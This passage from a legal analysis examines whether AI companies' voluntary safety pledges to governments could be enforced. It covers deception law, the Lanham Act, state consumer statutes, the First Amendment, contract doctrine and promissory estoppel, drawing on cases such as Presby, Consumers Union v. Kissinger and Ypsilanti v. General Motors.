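For a foreign signatory such as Mistral, the FTC would probably have to rely on injury to Americans. The FTC's 1983 policy statement treats injury and materiality as the same thing, so consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, even if they suffer no physical harm or large financial loss. An American business that picked Mistral's model because of a false claim about its safety thresholds would count as injured. If Naver misdescribed a service that it offered only in South Korea, and did all the work there, the FTC would have no case. Neither part of the test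 depends on which government received the pledge.

### Competitors and the Lanham Act

The FTC Act's definition of commerce does not require a statement to be an advertisement. The Lanham Act, a federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, is more demanding. It lets companies sue over false or misleading statements only if they were made in "commercial advertising or promotion". The lawyer Miller (2011) emphasises in *Not Just for Consumers* that the Act protects competitors. For example, a developer might want to sue under it after paying for outside testing and then losing a hospital contract to a rival that had pledged the same tests but skipped them.

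Courts commonly apply a four-part test. The statement must be commercial speech, come from a competitor of the plaintiff, be meant to influence consumers to buy the speaker's goods or services, and reach enough of the relevant buyers to count as advertising or promotion in that industry.

The closest decision on statements to officials is *Presby Environmental, Inc. v. Advanced Drainage Systems, Inc* (2014), a dispute between two makers of septic systems in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. Presby alleged that its competitor, ADS, had told regulators in Vermont and Indiana that its product was functionally equivalent to Presby's, and had given similar information to regulators in Massachusetts and New York. The law professor Tushnet (2014) reports in a summary of the case that the court dismissed the Lanham Act claims. It held that what a company tells its regulators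 is not commercial advertising, and that such statements are not usually meant to sway buyers. Presby objected that these regulators were gatekeepers, because ADS could not sell its product without their approval, but the court found that insufficient.

An AI company that had briefed officials in private could cite this ruling with some confidence. Its position would be even better than that of ADS. No official had to approve a model in return for the White House commitments, so a competitor could not make the gatekeeper argument. The ruling is less helpful for a pledge made in public. Presby complained only about what ADS had told regulators, not consumers, whereas the audience for the AI pledges included people who buy AI products. The competitor would still have to prove that the pledges were intended to make those people buy.

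(Presby had better luck with another claim. ADS had earlier settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to make such comparisons, and the court let part of the claim for breach of that agreement go ahead. The same words to the same regulators could be harmless under advertising law and still break a contract.)

The Tenth Circuit's *KetoNatural Pet Foods, Inc. v. Hill's Pet Nutrition, Inc.* (2026) is a better guide for public statements that do not look like advertisements. KetoNatural, which sells grain-free dog food, alleged that Hill's, a much larger competitor, had worked with vets and two non-profits to spread a false claim that grain-free diets were linked to heart disease in dogs. The district court dismissed the case, partly because it thought none of the statements were commercial speech. In July 2026 the appeal court revived it in part. It held that KetoNatural had plausibly alleged that some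 of Hill's own statements were false commercial speech, but that the challenged statements by the vets and non-profits were not commercial speech.

The court relied on three features that the Supreme Court had treated in *Bolger* as strong signs of commercial speech: the statement is an advertisement, it refers to a specific product, and the speaker has an economic motive. No single feature is decisive. The Hill's pages looked like pet-care advice, on topics such as protein in dogs' diets, with links to articles by vets. The court accepted that they were not a "classic advertising campaign" but said that they didn't need to be, and that a motive to sell can help show that a statement functions as an advertisement. It also cited its own earlier decision that a voicemail to distributors calling a competitor's president a "Satanist" was commercial speech.

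Like the Hill's pages, an AI company's safety page informs readers about a risk and may also give them the impression that the company's products are the safe ones. A competitor could argue that the company published it to win cautious customers. But the Hill's decision came at an early stage, when the court had to accept KetoNatural's allegations as true, and KetoNatural had described a marketing strategy and an accompanying change in sales. A competitor suing over a safety page would need similar facts. A page that only reproduced the White House list, without mentioning a product, would be a weak basis for a claim.

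The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's watchdog, has taken a broad view of what counts as an advertisement. In a 2021 case, it treated information about COVID policies on ACT, Inc.'s website as advertising, according to a guide to advertising law (ANA, 2024). However, the Division's decisions do not bind courts.

Even a page that counts as promotion may be too vague to support a claim. In 2020, the Ninth Circuit rejected a Lanham Act claim over YouTube's statements about its commitment to free speech, such as that everyone deserves a voice, because they were opinion or puffery. Courts would probably treat a boast about "responsible AI" the same way, but not a statement that independent experts had tested a model. If a company says that test results prove its model is safe, a competitor can also win by showing that the tests do not support that conclusion, without proving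 that the model is dangerous.

### State law: New York and Washington

Section 349 of New York's General Business Law forbids deceptive practices in "any business, trade or commerce". The state attorney general and anyone injured by a violation can sue. The state's highest court has narrowed this broad wording by requiring plaintiffs to show that the conduct was "consumer-oriented".

It did so in a case often called *Oswego Laborers*, which the New York Court of Appeals published as *Pension Fund v. Marine Bank* (1995). Two union funds had opened savings accounts at a bank. The branch manager gave them signature cards meant for profit-making businesses, whose accounts earned no interest on balances above a cap, initially $100,000. The funds were non-profits exempt from the cap, but the bank took about seven years to tell them it had not been paying the extra interest. They claimed to have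 lost $30,060.26.

The court held that plaintiffs must show that the practice has "a broader impact on consumers at large", though they need not prove repeated deception. It excluded private contract disputes unique to the parties, such as a negotiation to rent Shea Stadium. The union funds met this requirement because the bank had treated them like any other customer and given them its standard documents. They still had to prove that the bank's conduct would have misled a reasonable consumer in their position, and the court sent the case back because the facts on that point were in dispute.

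A pledge to a government partly resembles both the stadium rental and the savings account. Officials and a few companies negotiated the wording among themselves, which, like renting Shea Stadium, is far from an ordinary consumer transaction. But the public announcement could affect every user in much the same way, as the bank's standard forms could affect every non-profit that opened an account. The savings account seems the better comparison for a pledge that the company publicised, because the court looked at the effect on people in a similar position. The stadium is the better comparison for a promise that the company made in a private meeting and never publicised.

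Business customers can meet the requirement too. New York Appellate Digest describes a later case in which lawyers complained that a book of landlord and tenant law omitted or misstated some of the rules it was said to contain. The Court of Appeals accepted that the claim was consumer-oriented even though the buyers were professionals. It rejected the claim because the lawyers had not adequately alleged that the publisher had materially misled them. A hospital or law firm that bought an AI model could face the same difficulty. It would also have to show actual harm, though not necessarily a financial loss.

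New York came close to dropping the consumer requirement for its attorney general. Cubita and Turetsky (2026) explain in *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act* that a law signed in December 2025 allowed the attorney general to sue "regardless of whether or not" the conduct was consumer-oriented. The change would have removed an obvious defence for a company that had misled only officials. It met opposition, and the governor had already agreed with legislators to reverse it when she signed the law. According to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026), the repeal became law on 27 March 2026, less than six weeks after the provision's effective date. The attorney general kept new powers over unfair and abusive practices, and the law still has wording meant to cover out-of-state businesses that harm New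 Yorkers, which would include the many AI developers based in California.

Washington State's Consumer Protection Act defines "trade" and "commerce" much more broadly, to include the sale of assets or services and any commerce that directly or indirectly affects the people of the state. Like "affecting commerce" in Section 5, this language concerns how far the effects extend, and it does not require the statement to be promotional. A plaintiff must also show that the practice affects the public interest, which should not be difficult for a false safety claim about a model with many users in Washington.

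### The First Amendment limit

The Constitution may require a link with selling even where a statute does not. Commercial speech, which at its core only proposes a transaction, gets less protection under the First Amendment than other speech. As the Tenth Circuit noted in the pet food case, non-commercial speech on matters of public concern is protected even when it is false. The less a pledge resembles an offer to sell something, the harder it is for the government to punish it as false advertising. (A separate doctrine protects people who petition the government.)

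Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that the FTC has no jurisdiction over speech unless it can prove an economic motive. They make this argument in *Comments of TechFreedom*, their think tank's 31 July 2026 response to the FTC's proposed policy on the accuracy of AI systems. The FTC's own earlier statements give them some support. In 2023 it described its jurisdiction as "limited to commercial speech" in guidance on endorsements. Its 2024 rule against impersonation left out political and other non-commercial speech, to match the scope of its authority over acts "in or affecting commerce". So the FTC has read those words as limiting the kind of speech it can regulate, as well as its geographic reach. In the 2026 proposal, however, it calls a company's motives for deceiving consumers "irrelevant".

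A company that joins the president to reassure the public about its industry could easily be accused of having an economic motive. But TechFreedom acknowledges that such a motive alone is not enough, and a ceremony otherwise has little in common with an advertisement. The company offers nothing for sale there and may not mention a product. It is also discussing how the country should govern a new technology, which is clearly a matter of public concern.

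TechFreedom goes too far when it also argues that the FTC could not base a deception case on statements a company made "under political pressure", for example at a congressional hearing. Its reason is that the FTC's usual presumption that express claims are material would not cover them. But without the presumption, the FTC can still try to prove that a claim mattered, perhaps with a survey of buyers. The argument is also stronger for compelled statements than for voluntary ones. TechFreedom's other example is a proposed rule that would require AI companies to promise political neutrality to be eligible for federal contracts. A company that had called its White House pledge voluntary would have trouble arguing later that the government forced it to make the pledge.

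The cases TechFreedom cites also show how a company can lose this protection. In one, the FTC sued Agora Financial over a book about diabetes. The court declined to judge the book's medical theories but found two actionable misrepresentations in its advertising. The advertisements claimed that the method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, though part of it was entirely about diet. They also claimed that it was "scientifically proven" to reverse diabetes in 28 days, though there was no evidence of any such test. By the same reasoning, the FTC could leave a developer's opinions on AI policy alone and still challenge a sales page that falsely claimed outside experts had tested the model.

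The table compares the four statutes only on these points. Under each one, a plaintiff or regulator would still have to prove that the statement was false or misleading.

| Statute | Spoken at a ceremony | Posted on a company policy page | Used in sales material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | Within the statute's reach, but the company has a serious First Amendment defence | Within reach; the defence weakens if the page promotes a product | Covered |
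| Lanham Act | Probably not advertising or promotion | Possibly, if the page helps to sell a product | Covered, if a competitor is likely to suffer harm |
| New York, section 349 | Arguable, because the public announcement could affect consumers at large | Probably consumer-oriented if customers are among the intended readers | Covered |
| Washington's Consumer Protection Act | Probably within the broad definition of commerce, with the same First Amendment defence | Probably within the definition; the defence weakens if the page promotes a product | Covered |

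## Could a pledge be a contract?

Under deception law, a company can usually drop a pledge by clearly announcing that it is doing so, but an announcement would not release it from a contract. An American contract needs reasonably definite terms and consideration, meaning each side gives or promises something in exchange. Anyone alleging a contract with the federal government must also prove that both sides intended to contract and that the official who made the deal had authority to make it. It is doubtful that the AI pledges meet any of these requirements.

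### Intention, terms, consideration and authority

Courts judge intention by what people wrote and did, not by what they privately thought. They will not enforce a promise if the parties made it clear that they did not want it to be legally binding. The White House came close to making this clear in 2023, when it described the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations. The 2026 accord is signed and has no such sentence, so its text leaves more room for argument. But Trump called it "morally binding", and he would have had no reason to add "morally" if he thought he had signed a contract. The Hindustan Times reports that he also called it "almost like a constitution", but that phrase probably doesn't support either side.

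The terms must be definite enough for a court to tell whether a company broke its promise and what the remedy should be. The law firm Slaughter and May objected in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the testing commitment gives no detail about what the tests will look like or who will do them. This is slightly unfair, because the White House text mentions "independent domain experts" and lists risks that deserve attention, such as a model's ability to copy itself. But it doesn't specify how many experts are needed, what methods they should use, or how long they should have, so a developer that gave two academics a weekend with its model could claim to have complied.

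Even the clearer clauses would be hard to remedy if broken. Courts normally award money to put the injured side where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If a company failed to publish a report on a new model, the government would struggle to show that it had lost any particular sum. A judge could order the company to publish, but would first have to decide what the report should contain.

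Consideration is probably the biggest obstacle. The companies got good publicity and a presidential event, but there is little sign that anyone bargained for these in return for safety testing. A government promise to hold off on regulating is a stronger candidate, since a promise not to do something one could have done can be good consideration. In 2023, however, the White House promised the opposite, writing in the preface to the commitments that it would "continue to take executive action and pursue bipartisan legislation". The Seoul text contains no promise by either government, and the 2026 accord leaves open whether its steps should become law. Some companies may have hoped that a pledge would make regulation less likely, but hoping for a benefit does not make it part of an exchange.

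The companies' promises to each other might fill this gap in the accord. Republic World reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and mutual promises can be consideration for one another. On that theory, the claim would belong to another signatory, so Google, for instance, could sue Meta for failing to hire an outside auditor. Google would still have to show that both companies meant to give each other that right, and nothing in the accord suggests they did.

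The last requirement, that the official have authority to make the contract, protects the government from unauthorized promises by its own officials. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government agent had told Idaho farmers that the government would insure their reseeded wheat, although the regulations excluded it. When the crop failed, the Supreme Court refused to hold the government to the agent's word, because people who deal with the government take the risk that an official lacks authority. Most federal contracts therefore go through specially appointed contracting officers. None of the three AI pledges cites a statute authorizing anyone to make a contract. This objection is weaker for the 2026 accord because the president signed it, but even a president has no power to promise a company, publicly or privately, that Congress won't legislate.

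### The steel undertakings

The nearest American precedent is *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Henry A. Kissinger* (1974), a case about steel imports decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. According to Judge McGowan's opinion, American steel imports rose more than tenfold between 1958 and 1968, with most coming from Japan and the European Communities. Members of Congress introduced bills to impose quotas, but the executive branch feared that mandatory quotas would provoke retaliation and be hard to end. State Department officials therefore spent the second half of 1968 in talks with the foreign producers, whose associations then wrote to the Secretary of State that they intended to limit their shipments for three years. In May 1972 the associations, now joined by the British industry, sent new letters covering 1972 to 1974.

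The 1972 letters were precise. The Japanese producers set a limit of 6.498 million short tons for the first year, and the Europeans set one of just over 8 million. Both limits would grow by 2.5% in each of the next two years, and products such as stainless steel had separate limits. The producers offered to consult the American government about any problems and expected the same in return. They also wrote that they assumed the United States would not restrict their exports unilaterally.

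Consumers Union sued the State Department officials and the producers. It dropped its claim that the arrangement broke antitrust law, but still argued that the president had regulated foreign trade without following the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which required steps such as investigations and public hearings before he could limit imports. Nobody asked the court to enforce the letters, but the judges had to decide whether they were enforceable, because the majority thought Congress had reserved only enforceable import limits for itself.

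The court ruled for the government by two votes to one. McGowan wrote that the undertakings stated the producers' intent and were not presented as enforceable, whether as contracts or as law. The executive could not penalise a producer that exceeded its limit, and the president remained free to restrict imports if he changed his mind. The formal wording and exact figures did not make the undertakings enforceable. McGowan compared the episode to what all presidents do when they warn an industry that they will act unless it changes its behaviour voluntarily. Judge Danaher, who agreed with him, called it "jawboning".

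McGowan also considered what happened when producers exceeded their limits, as the Japanese did in 1969 and all the foreign producers did in some respect in 1972. The government asked for consultations, and the excess came off the next year's quota, but the government never turned the extra steel away. McGowan took this as further evidence that nobody regarded the letters as legally binding. Judge Leventhal, who dissented, drew almost the opposite conclusion, because producers who made up for their excess were behaving as if they owed something.

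Leventhal's dissent is the best available argument for treating a voluntary pledge as an agreement. He pointed out that companies that have fought hard for American customers do not give up sales for nothing. These producers gave up sales on the understanding that the government would consult them and would not restrict imports unilaterally, and he thought this exchange would supply consideration if the law required any. He gave little weight to the word "voluntary" because it applies equally well to binding business agreements. He added that promissory estoppel, which can enforce a promise without a contract, might bind the producers too. His greatest concern was that the president had made a detailed deal without the public hearings at which steel buyers could have objected.

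Like the steel letters, the AI pledges were promises of restraint that companies made to the executive branch while legislation was a possibility. In both cases everyone called the arrangement voluntary, and the White House announced it. But the AI pledges mostly lack the features that persuaded Leventhal. They contain no figures comparable to the tonnages, and the companies did not make them conditional on the government's holding back. A judge who agreed with the dissent about steel could therefore still reject a contract claim over AI. The president's signature on the 2026 accord adds little to the exchange, because the text requires nothing of him.

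The case is a limited precedent because it decided how far the president's power extends, and because the government and the steel companies both wanted the court to find that the letters were not binding. If a future administration sued a developer over a broken pledge, it would have to argue that the pledge was binding and explain why earlier administrations had called it voluntary. McGowan also warned against "straining" to give such undertakings a legal effect that nobody had intended.

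### English law and the Seoul commitments

The British government helped announce the Seoul commitments, so a dispute over them could conceivably reach an English court. English law requires an intention to create legal relations as a separate element of every contract. Judges assess that intention objectively, presuming that family members making domestic arrangements do not intend legal consequences and that businesses making commercial agreements do. Businesses can displace the second presumption with clear words. In *Rose and Frank Co v JR Crompton & Bros* (1925), companies in the paper trade had written that their arrangement was not a legal agreement and that they "honourably" pledged themselves to it, and the House of Lords held that it was not a binding contract.

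The commercial presumption probably would not apply to the Seoul commitments. The companies were not selling anything to the two governments, and they made their pledge at a diplomatic summit. The claimant would probably have to prove an intention to be bound, using a text that refers to "voluntary commitments".

English courts also distinguish between a promise about the future and a statement of present policy. The leading case is *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989). The bank Kleinwort agreed to lend up to £10 million to a tin-trading subsidiary of Malaysia Mining. The parent refused to guarantee the loan but wrote a "letter of comfort" stating that its policy was to ensure that the subsidiary could always meet its liabilities to the bank. The tin market collapsed in 1985, the subsidiary went into liquidation, and the parent declined to pay.

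The trial judge found for the bank, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. It held that the parent had truthfully described its policy at the time and had not promised to keep it. The background mattered because the bank knew the parent had refused a guarantee, and the bank had charged a higher rate to make up for it. The court thought the parent had accepted only a moral responsibility, which is very close to Trump's description of the 2026 accord. The parent did use the language of a promise elsewhere in the letter, where it confirmed that it "will not" reduce its financial interest in the subsidiary while the loan was outstanding.

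The Seoul text is mixed by this standard. According to the copy in AGORA, companies are to set out the processes "they intend to follow" if a model exceeds their thresholds, which is a statement of policy like the one in Kleinwort. But they also "commit not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they cannot keep below the thresholds. That looks much more like a promise, so the distinction doesn't rule it out as a contract. The claimant would still need to prove intention and would also need consideration, because English law enforces a promise without consideration only if the promisor makes a deed, a formal document that the Seoul text does not resemble.

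All of this assumes that English law applies. The Seoul text names no governing law or court, and it doesn't specify to whom the companies owe their promises. If an English court treated the pledge as a civil or commercial contract, it would decide which law applies using EU rules that Britain has kept. When a contract names no law, the court would usually apply the law of the home country of the party whose performance characterises the deal. Here that would be the company, since the governments promised nothing. OpenAI's pledge might then fall under Californian law, Mistral's under French law and Naver's under South Korean law, unless the court found a much closer connection with another country.

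To decide which country's law applies, American courts weigh connections such as where the parties negotiated and where they are to perform. The place of negotiation would help little, because the summit's meetings were mostly virtual, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). The choice could affect the result, because French and South Korean law do not require consideration. A claim against Mistral or Naver might therefore avoid what would be the most serious problem for a claim against OpenAI. The claimant would still have to show that the company meant to be legally bound.

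### Could a member of the public sue?

The companies made their pledges for the public's benefit, and people can sometimes enforce a contract that others made. American law lets intended beneficiaries do this, but not incidental ones, who would merely have been better off if the contract had been performed. If I pay a builder to repair your roof, you may be an intended beneficiary, while a neighbour whose house would have gained value from a tidier street is an incidental one.

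Members of the public rarely count as intended beneficiaries of a promise to the government. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), the federal government had paid companies to train and employ disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles. Residents sued, alleging that the companies had not provided the jobs. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not enforce the contracts, even though the programme was meant to help them. The contracts required the companies to refund the government if they fell short, and let a government officer settle disputes. The majority concluded that the government had meant to improve the neighbourhood as a whole, not to give each resident a claim for damages.

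An AI user would have a weaker case than the residents. The contracts in Martinez were undoubtedly binding, involved real money and concerned a defined group, whereas the AI pledges are supposed to benefit almost everyone. The user could reply that the pledges lack the refund and dispute clauses on which the majority relied, but that is only because they contain no remedies at all. The watermark clause may give users their best claim, since it is expressly for their benefit, but even there the companies did not indicate that users could sue.

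The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Drug manufacturers had signed standard agreements with the federal health department that capped the prices they could charge certain clinics and hospitals. The county, which ran some of these facilities, sued the manufacturers for overcharging. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Congress had set the price limits by statute but had not allowed the facilities to sue under it, and the agreements only recorded the manufacturers' consent to those limits. A suit under the agreements would have bypassed Congress's decision.

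That reasoning does not apply well to the AI pledges of 2023 and 2024. They went beyond what any federal statute required, so a user who sued over them would not be evading a statute. But the Court also restated the general rule that an outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties intended it, and that rule alone would defeat most claims. English law makes such claims somewhat easier. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term that purports to benefit a group they belong to, unless the parties did not intend outsiders to enforce it. A claimant under any of these rules must first prove that there is a contract.

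### Signed agreements with testing institutes

AI companies have also made less public agreements with governments, which look much more like contracts. In August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to give the companies feedback on safety. Each side gets something from the other, unlike in the White House commitments.

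The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Companies probably would not hand over such models without binding confidentiality rules, but neither announcement includes the text of the agreements or mentions whether they are binding. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), the journalist Fiona Jackson calls the first two memoranda "non-legally binding". That is what "memorandum of understanding" usually means, but a memorandum with definite terms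 and an exchange can be a contract if the parties intended one, whatever its title.

Britain has been more open. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) looks like a contract in several respects, since it gives the parties' legal names and addresses, runs for 36 months and has a signatory for each side. The company is to give the UK AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. Yet the memorandum is expressly "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any existing or future binding agreements". Nearly the same words appear in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*. The Australian Government's memorandum with Anthropic (2026) is likewise "not intended to have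 legal effect".

These clauses could help either side in an argument about the Seoul commitments. British officials wrote both "voluntary" and "not legally binding", which suggests that they did not think "voluntary" was enough. The Seoul text has only "voluntary", so a claimant could argue that its drafters left the legal question open. But the later drafters were probably just being careful. If the British government did not want to be able to sue Google DeepMind over a signed, three-year promise of access to its models, it is unlikely to have wanted that power over a looser promise by 16 companies at a summit.

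The British clauses allow for separate binding agreements. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a further research memorandum with the company, which covers shared access to data and ideas, but does not specify the memorandum's legal status. In the United States, a statute lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research agreements, which can be enforceable contracts. NIST has not announced whether any of its AI testing agreements take that form.

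Even less is public about a newer American arrangement. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to create a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models before release. In August the White House told reporters that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, participants or legal basis, according to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). El-Mallawany is a lawyer at Protect Democracy, a non-profit that sued four federal bodies on 1 September for the text, the names of the participants and any records of the legal authority behind it. CBS News reported later that month that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Until someone releases the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies that joined have made a contract or another voluntary pledge.

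## Could promissory estoppel make a pledge enforceable?

Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce a promise that isn't a contract when someone has relied on it. A contract claim over an AI pledge would probably fail because the government gave the companies nothing in exchange, but promissory estoppel doesn't require an exchange. The government would instead have to show that it acted, or held back from acting, because of the pledge. The most obvious candidate is a decision not to regulate.

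### The rule in section 90

American courts usually start from section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement is not itself law, but most states have adopted this section in some form. Applied to an AI pledge, it requires a claimant to show that:

1. the company made a promise;
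2. the company should reasonably have expected the promise to make the recipient, or a third person, act or hold back from acting;
3. the promise did have that effect;
4. the court can avoid injustice only by enforcing the promise.

*Tax Abatements and Promissory Estoppel* (Lett, 1995) traces the doctrine to promises of gifts. In an 1898 Nebraska case, a grandfather promised to support his granddaughter if she chose not to work, and the court enforced the promise against his estate although she had given nothing for it. Courts later extended the doctrine to business. In *Drennan v. Star Paving Co.* (1958), the California Supreme Court held a subcontractor to its price because a general contractor had used it to calculate its own bid for the whole job.

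Section 90 also lets the judge limit the remedy "as justice requires". A claimant may therefore recover only what it lost by relying on the promise, not what the promise would have been worth. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a Minnesota pharmacist quit his job for a new one, and the new employer then withdrew its offer. The court allowed him to recover what he lost by quitting and by turning down another offer, but not the salary he would have earned in the new job. Under that approach, a government that spent $200,000 preparing to review a company's safety reports might recover that money without getting the reports.

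### Ypsilanti and General Motors

The closest precedent for a claim over an AI pledge is the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993), in which a local government tried to hold a company to what its managers had said in public. General Motors (GM) had two plants in Ypsilanti, and the township had granted it eleven tax abatements under a state law meant to create and protect jobs. The case concerned two of these, granted in 1984 and 1988 for the Willow Run plant, which employed more than 4,000 people. Each halved the personal property tax on a new investment for 12 years. The 1988 abatement covered a $75 million project to build the Chevrolet Caprice.

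At the public hearing on the 1988 application, the plant manager, Harvey Williams, read a statement saying that, given "favorable market demand", the project would allow Willow Run to "continue production and maintain continuous employment for our employees". The township board approved the abatement unanimously. In December 1991 GM announced that it would move the work to Arlington, Texas. It blamed record losses and weak sales of the Caprice, which had fallen below 100,000 a year against a forecast of 330,000.

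The township sued. After a trial, the judge found that the abatement law and GM's application had not created a contract, but ruled that promissory estoppel required GM to keep Caprice production at Willow Run as long as it made the model. He thought Williams had clearly promised that, if the township granted the abatement, GM would build the car there and not just move the work elsewhere. He said it would be grossly unfair to let GM leave after it had "lulled" local people into giving up millions of dollars in taxes. In February 1993 he ordered GM not to transfer production.

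The Court of Appeals reversed the decision later that year because it found no promise. Companies seeking an abatement naturally talk about jobs, and the statute required applicants to certify that their project was reasonably likely to create or keep them, so the court did not treat such talk as evidence of a commitment. It read Williams's statement as an expectation that depended on market demand, and as the kind of hyperbole a company uses to get a tax benefit.

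The court added that the township could not reasonably have relied on a promise even if GM had made one. At the same hearing, the chairman of the county commission had complained that GM had given no commitments and "might move tomorrow or two years from now". Another speaker said the company was "not promising anything". No board member disagreed, and the board attached no condition to its approval.

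The Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear the case, and GM closed the plant. Lett argues that the trial judge was right and that the appeal court should not have overturned his finding that GM had made a promise. The criticism is reasonable because whether someone made a promise is largely a question of fact, and the trial judge had heard the witnesses. Another judge or a jury could also read corporate assurances differently from the appeal court.

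Some of the AI pledges are much closer to promises than anything Williams said. He described what an investment would "allow". The companies in the White House text "commit to" publishing reports, and those in the Seoul text "commit not to" develop or deploy models whose risks they cannot contain. A court could not easily dismiss these clauses as puffery.

A government would find it harder to prove reasonable reliance than the township did. In Ypsilanti, the people who pointed out that GM had promised nothing were mostly local residents and officials from another body. The government itself called the AI pledges voluntary or only "morally binding", so it would have difficulty persuading a judge that it had reasonably treated them as firmer commitments.

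Lett also quotes a *Detroit Free Press* editorial about a dilemma in the case. Businesses might stop accepting abatements if accepting one bound them to stay, but communities might stop granting them if it did not. Governments that collect voluntary pledges have a similar problem, because if a court enforced one, companies would probably refuse to make any more or have their lawyers add a disclaimer.

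### Public bodies that won and lost

Public bodies have had more success when someone promised them a fixed sum of money and they spent their own money as a result. Judge Howe describes such a case in *Bingham v. Board of Comm'rs of Marion Co* (1876), an Indiana Supreme Court decision. The county would pay for most of a bridge over a stream called Pleasant Run only if people nearby paid for the abutments and approaches. In March 1874 a group of them signed a paper containing the words "bind ourselves to pay," each with an amount beside their name. The amounts totaled $2,475, of which J. J. Bingham pledged $200.

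The county accepted the pledges in May, spent at least $500 on plans and advertising, and awarded the building contracts on 17 June. Two days later Bingham gave notice that he would not pay. The court held him to his pledge, calling it a binding contract because there was not yet a separate doctrine to apply (the scholar Samuel Williston coined the phrase "promissory estoppel" in 1920). But the court rejected his withdrawal because the county had already taken on large expenses "on the faith of" his signature, which is very close to the modern reasoning.

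An AI pledge has little in common with Bingham's $200 pledge. Bingham wrote that he was binding himself, he named an amount, and the county could prove what it had spent. Under the Restatement, charitable pledges are now enforceable even without proof of reliance, but that rule wouldn't cover an AI pledge, since a company that promises to test its own products is not making a donation.

A government would also have to accept any conditions in the pledge. In 1918 citizens of Livingston County, Kentucky, pledged $5,137.50 toward a road between Smithland and Iuka, on the condition that it was the first one built under a state aid scheme. The county worked on three other roads first, finishing one of them, and had graded less than half of the Smithland–Iuka road when it sued for the money in 1925. It argued that the condition did not apply because the state had meanwhile changed how it funded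 roads. Sandidge (1927), in *Livingston County v. Evans*, called this argument "plausible but not convincing", and the county lost. The White House commitments are also conditional, since the companies intend them to last only until regulations cover substantially the same issues. If a company could show that such regulations were in place, a court might well decide that its promise had ended.

A more recent case from New York shows how a change of policy can end reliance. The Town of Huntington tried to hold the Long Island Power Authority to assurances that it would not challenge property taxes on certain power plants. According to the Commercial Division Blog's *Town's Promissory Estoppel Claim Against LIPA Fails* (2018), the judge found the informal assurances too inconsistent and indefinite to enforce. The town also had letters from 1997 warning that the written agreement did not match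 the assurances. The judge added that relying on them after 2010 was unreasonable, because the first tax challenges that year had put the town on notice of the change in policy. By the same logic, an AI company that publicly abandoned a pledge would risk liability only for what others had done in reliance on it before the announcement.

### Did any government hold back?

No government built a bridge or other public work because of the three AI pledges, so a government would probably argue that it relied on them by not regulating. In principle, Section 90 allows this argument because it covers "action or forbearance", and courts have enforced promises that caused people to pass up an opportunity.

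Lett describes a good example, *State Bank of Standish v. Curry*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1993, between the two Ypsilanti rulings. The Currys were dairy farmers who borrowed from the bank every year. When they were considering a government scheme that paid farmers to sell their herds and leave the business, they asked the bank whether it would keep supporting them if they stayed. Bank officers told them not to worry. The Currys then submitted a bid of more than twice what they thought would be competitive, which effectively meant staying in farming. The bank refused their next loan, and they defaulted. The court reinstated a jury verdict in their favour.

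The Biden administration could hardly claim that the White House commitments of 2023 had similarly persuaded it to hold off on regulating. In the week the first companies made their pledges, Kelley Drye noted that the administration was already developing an executive order. It issued Executive Order 14110 about three months later, on 30 October. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, which was part of what the companies had promised to do voluntarily.

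The 2026 accord gives the government a better argument. Outlook India described it as a White House-backed alternative to immediate regulation, and Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it made self-regulation Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. The government promised nothing in return, but that matters much less for promissory estoppel than for a contract claim. The companies only needed to foresee that officials would hold off on regulating, and executives who signed a safety pact beside the president during a public debate about regulation surely could.

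Proving that the accord caused the government to hold back is much harder. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation because it wanted to promote the domestic industry. If Trump would have refused to regulate anyway, the companies' promises didn't change his decision. The accord may even have resulted from his opposition to regulation. A company's lawyers would look for earlier speeches in which he said he did not want to "stifle" AI.

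The government also kept up some of its work on AI. The FTC's investigation of several AI companies became public the day after the signing, and a White House task force began considering how existing liability laws apply to them. A company could cite this as evidence that officials never relied on self-policing, but the evidence is not very strong, because an administration can enforce existing laws while putting off new ones.

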